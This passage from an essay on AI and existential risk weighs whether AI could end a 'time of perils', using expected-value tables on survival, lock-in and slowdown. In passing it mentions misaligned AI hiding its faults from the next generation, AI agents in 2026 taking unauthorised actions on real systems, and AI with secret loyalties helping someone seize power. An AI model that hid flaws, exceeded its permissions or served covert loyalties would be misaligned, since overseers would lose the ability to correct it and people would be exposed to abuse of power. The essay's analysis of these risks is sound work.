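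Company leaders claim more than the measurements support. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". AI clearly helps to build AI, but nobody has shown that this process is now speeding itself up.

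### How fast AI would have to improve

The pessimist can argue for a short perilous period without assuming a singularity. Thorstad considers a thousandfold increase over twenty years too slow for an intelligence explosion, but his own model of existential risk uses centuries as its unit of time, and twenty years is only a fifth of that unit. Even a development that took a hundred years would come early enough to keep the perilous period short.

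Many experts who reject the idea of an explosion still expect powerful AI well within that time. In a June 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expected date was 2050. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. AGI in this sense might still fall far short of what Shulman and Bostrom have in mind.

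Slow progress is a bigger problem for the idea of a single controlling power. Thorstad points out that it gives rivals time to compete and everyone else time to react, so one project is less likely to gain control of the world. Safety would then depend on many powerful groups agreeing to limits. AI might help by detecting cheating, but it couldn't make governments agree to them. The pessimist would again be relying on institutions, which have not yet produced a lasting fall in the largest risks.

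### Outcomes between catastrophe and safety

Step 2 leaves out a third possibility, in which AI neither destroys humanity nor makes it safe. Even if one generation of AI is aligned, the next might not be. If developers release a new generation every five years and each has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the risk over a century, or twenty generations, is about 18%, close to the pessimist's present estimate. To reduce the risk per century to 0.01%, the chance for each generation would have to be about 1 in 200,000, or people would have to stop building more powerful AI.

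Pessimists hope that each generation of AI will help align the next. That may work if the helper is trustworthy, but a slightly misaligned system could pass its faults on or hide them. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the term "alignment survival story" for the hope that people will give human values to extremely powerful AI. They doubt it, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human ones.

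In 2026, AI agents from leading developers repeatedly took unauthorised actions on real computer systems, which supports some of this doubt. The agents were far less capable than the AI in Bostrom's argument, and the incidents fell far short of an existential catastrophe. But developers who can't reliably control present systems have no basis for assuming they could control much stronger ones.

Alignment also has to mean more than obedience, because an AI system that did exactly what its owner wanted would be very dangerous if the owner wanted to kill millions of people. For AI to end the danger, people must either keep the most powerful systems away from such owners or build systems that refuse to help them.

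### Decades of new weapons in a few years

Even aligned AI could make the period more dangerous by speeding up science. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do research could produce decades' worth of new technologies within a few years. Some of those technologies would be weapons. People and governments would have to respond at roughly their present speed, since AI doesn't make elections or treaty negotiations ten times faster. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had run at ten times its actual speed, Kennedy would have had about 31 hours instead of thirteen days to resolve it.

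AI could shorten the period of danger by speeding up invention, without reducing the total risk. Suppose that the next five centuries of technology would carry a 20% risk per century, after which the risk would drop to 0.01% per century. Humanity would have a 33% chance of surviving the five centuries. If AI brings all of that technology this century and each invention is as dangerous as before, the chance of survival is still 33%, but the whole 67% risk falls within this century.

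By Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 670v instead of 82v, because the programme would apply to all of the danger rather than only the first fifth. This comparison makes faster development look better than it is, since removing a tenth of the risk is harder when more dangers arrive at once. Faster development may also make each danger worse. If it doubled the danger from every invention, humanity's chance of survival would fall to about 11%.

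Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people can't leave all these problems to superintelligent AI, because some problems will arise before it exists or before anyone has reason to trust it. An AI system that can design a weapon might not be able to design a defence against it, or to persuade a government to deploy that defence. The order in which AI gains these abilities therefore matters as much as how powerful it finally becomes.

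### A safe order that is bad

A world government that nobody could overthrow might end the risk of extinction by creating a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Techniques that could preserve a constitution for millions of years could work as well for a cruel one as for a good one. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that events this century could have predictable effects for as long as civilisation lasts, even if humanity survives.

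AI could make tyranny easier to establish. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought warns that even democratic countries might become autocratic once armies and economies no longer depend on human labour. It cites research on three ways AI could help someone seize power: AI systems could be loyal to a leader rather than to the law, they could have secret loyalties, or a small group could gain sole access to the most powerful systems. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but serious danger that human-level AI will concentrate the world's wealth so severely that democratic institutions break down and tyranny follows.

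The next table shows how much this matters. A programme cuts this century's extinction risk from 20% to 18%. AI then creates a lasting order next century, with an extinction risk of 0.01% per century. If that order is certain to be good, the programme is worth about 200v.

| Chance that the lasting order is bad | Value if a bad order is worth nothing | Value if it is as bad as a good one is good |
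|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180v | 160v |
| 30% | 140v | 80v |
| 50% | 100v | 0 |
| 70% | 60v | −80v |

In the last column, preventing extinction can do more harm than good on average. Someone who thinks a bad order is likely would do better to work on how people govern AI than on survival alone.

### Keeping options open

To avoid a bad order, Forethought recommends making major decisions temporary. New laws and institutions would lapse unless people renewed them, as Thomas Jefferson wanted constitutions to lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded the satellite network Intelsat began with interim agreements and replaced them with definitive ones about nine years later.

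This advice conflicts with the pessimist's need for lasting safety. Suppose governments must renew a ban on dangerous technology every twenty years and have a 99% chance of doing so each time. The ban then has about a 5% chance of lapsing in a century. If every lapse brought back a century of 20% risk, the average risk would be about 1% per century, a hundred times the 0.01% in the table. Reaching 0.01% would require the chance of failure at each renewal to be about 1 in 10,000.

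A possible compromise is to make only a few rules permanent, such as bans on weapons that could kill everyone. That would require an enforcer strong enough to uphold those rules forever but unable to use its strength for anything else. No government has ever worked that way. AI might make it possible, if engineers could build a system that enforced those rules and refused every other order, even from its makers.

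### Slowing down

Leading developers increasingly describe advanced AI as a dangerous transition. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called it a rite of passage for humanity. He opened with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment.

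That month, more than twenty researchers also published a joint paper on the pace of AI. They included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (Exame, September 2026), they suggested that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They based this on what they called tentative extrapolations.

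Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that the AI industry as a whole needn't slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. By then, OpenAI had paused training its latest models, according to the Associated Press. The pause shows that a company can stop for a while on its own, but rivals can use the time to catch up.

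Forethought sees the same problem between the United States and China. If one slows down, the other has a reason to speed up. But the two countries would face this choice many times and could probably detect each other's cheating, which makes cooperation easier. Both governments also have a reason to slow down, because an economy that doubles every six months could remove them from power. A slowdown in software would be the hardest to enforce, because new chip factories and power stations take years to build and are much easier to see.

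Slower AI development would give people more time to test systems and prepare defences. But Amodei's proposals are about getting through the dangerous period, and a world that got through it could still face high risk in the next century.

### What would have to be true

The timing is the easiest part of the argument for pessimists to defend. AI could keep the period of danger short if it becomes able to manage the largest risks within a century or two, which many experts think likely, and if humanity survives AI's arrival. Pessimists already include the danger of that arrival in their risk estimate for this century, so they shouldn't count it again when they estimate survivors' prospects.

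Keeping the risk very low afterwards is much harder. The protection would have to cover everyone able to build a dangerous weapon or AI system, including any settlers who left for other stars, because a single exception could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Each later generation of AI would have to be at least as trustworthy as the one before, or people would have to stop creating new generations. All the remaining ways the system could fail, including mistakes that every copy shares, would together have to cause a catastrophe less than once in 10,000 centuries. The system would also have to leave room for a good future.

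Suppose there is a 50% chance that protection will cover everyone, a 20% chance that it will then be stable enough, and a 50% chance that such an order will be good rather than worthless. The chance of all three is then 5%, and the programme in the last table is worth about 10v. If the order also lowered the risk to Shulman's one in a million per century, the programme would be worth about 1,000v. The 20% is the hardest figure to defend, because it rests on reasoning about what AI could do, and no human institution has come close to lasting that long.
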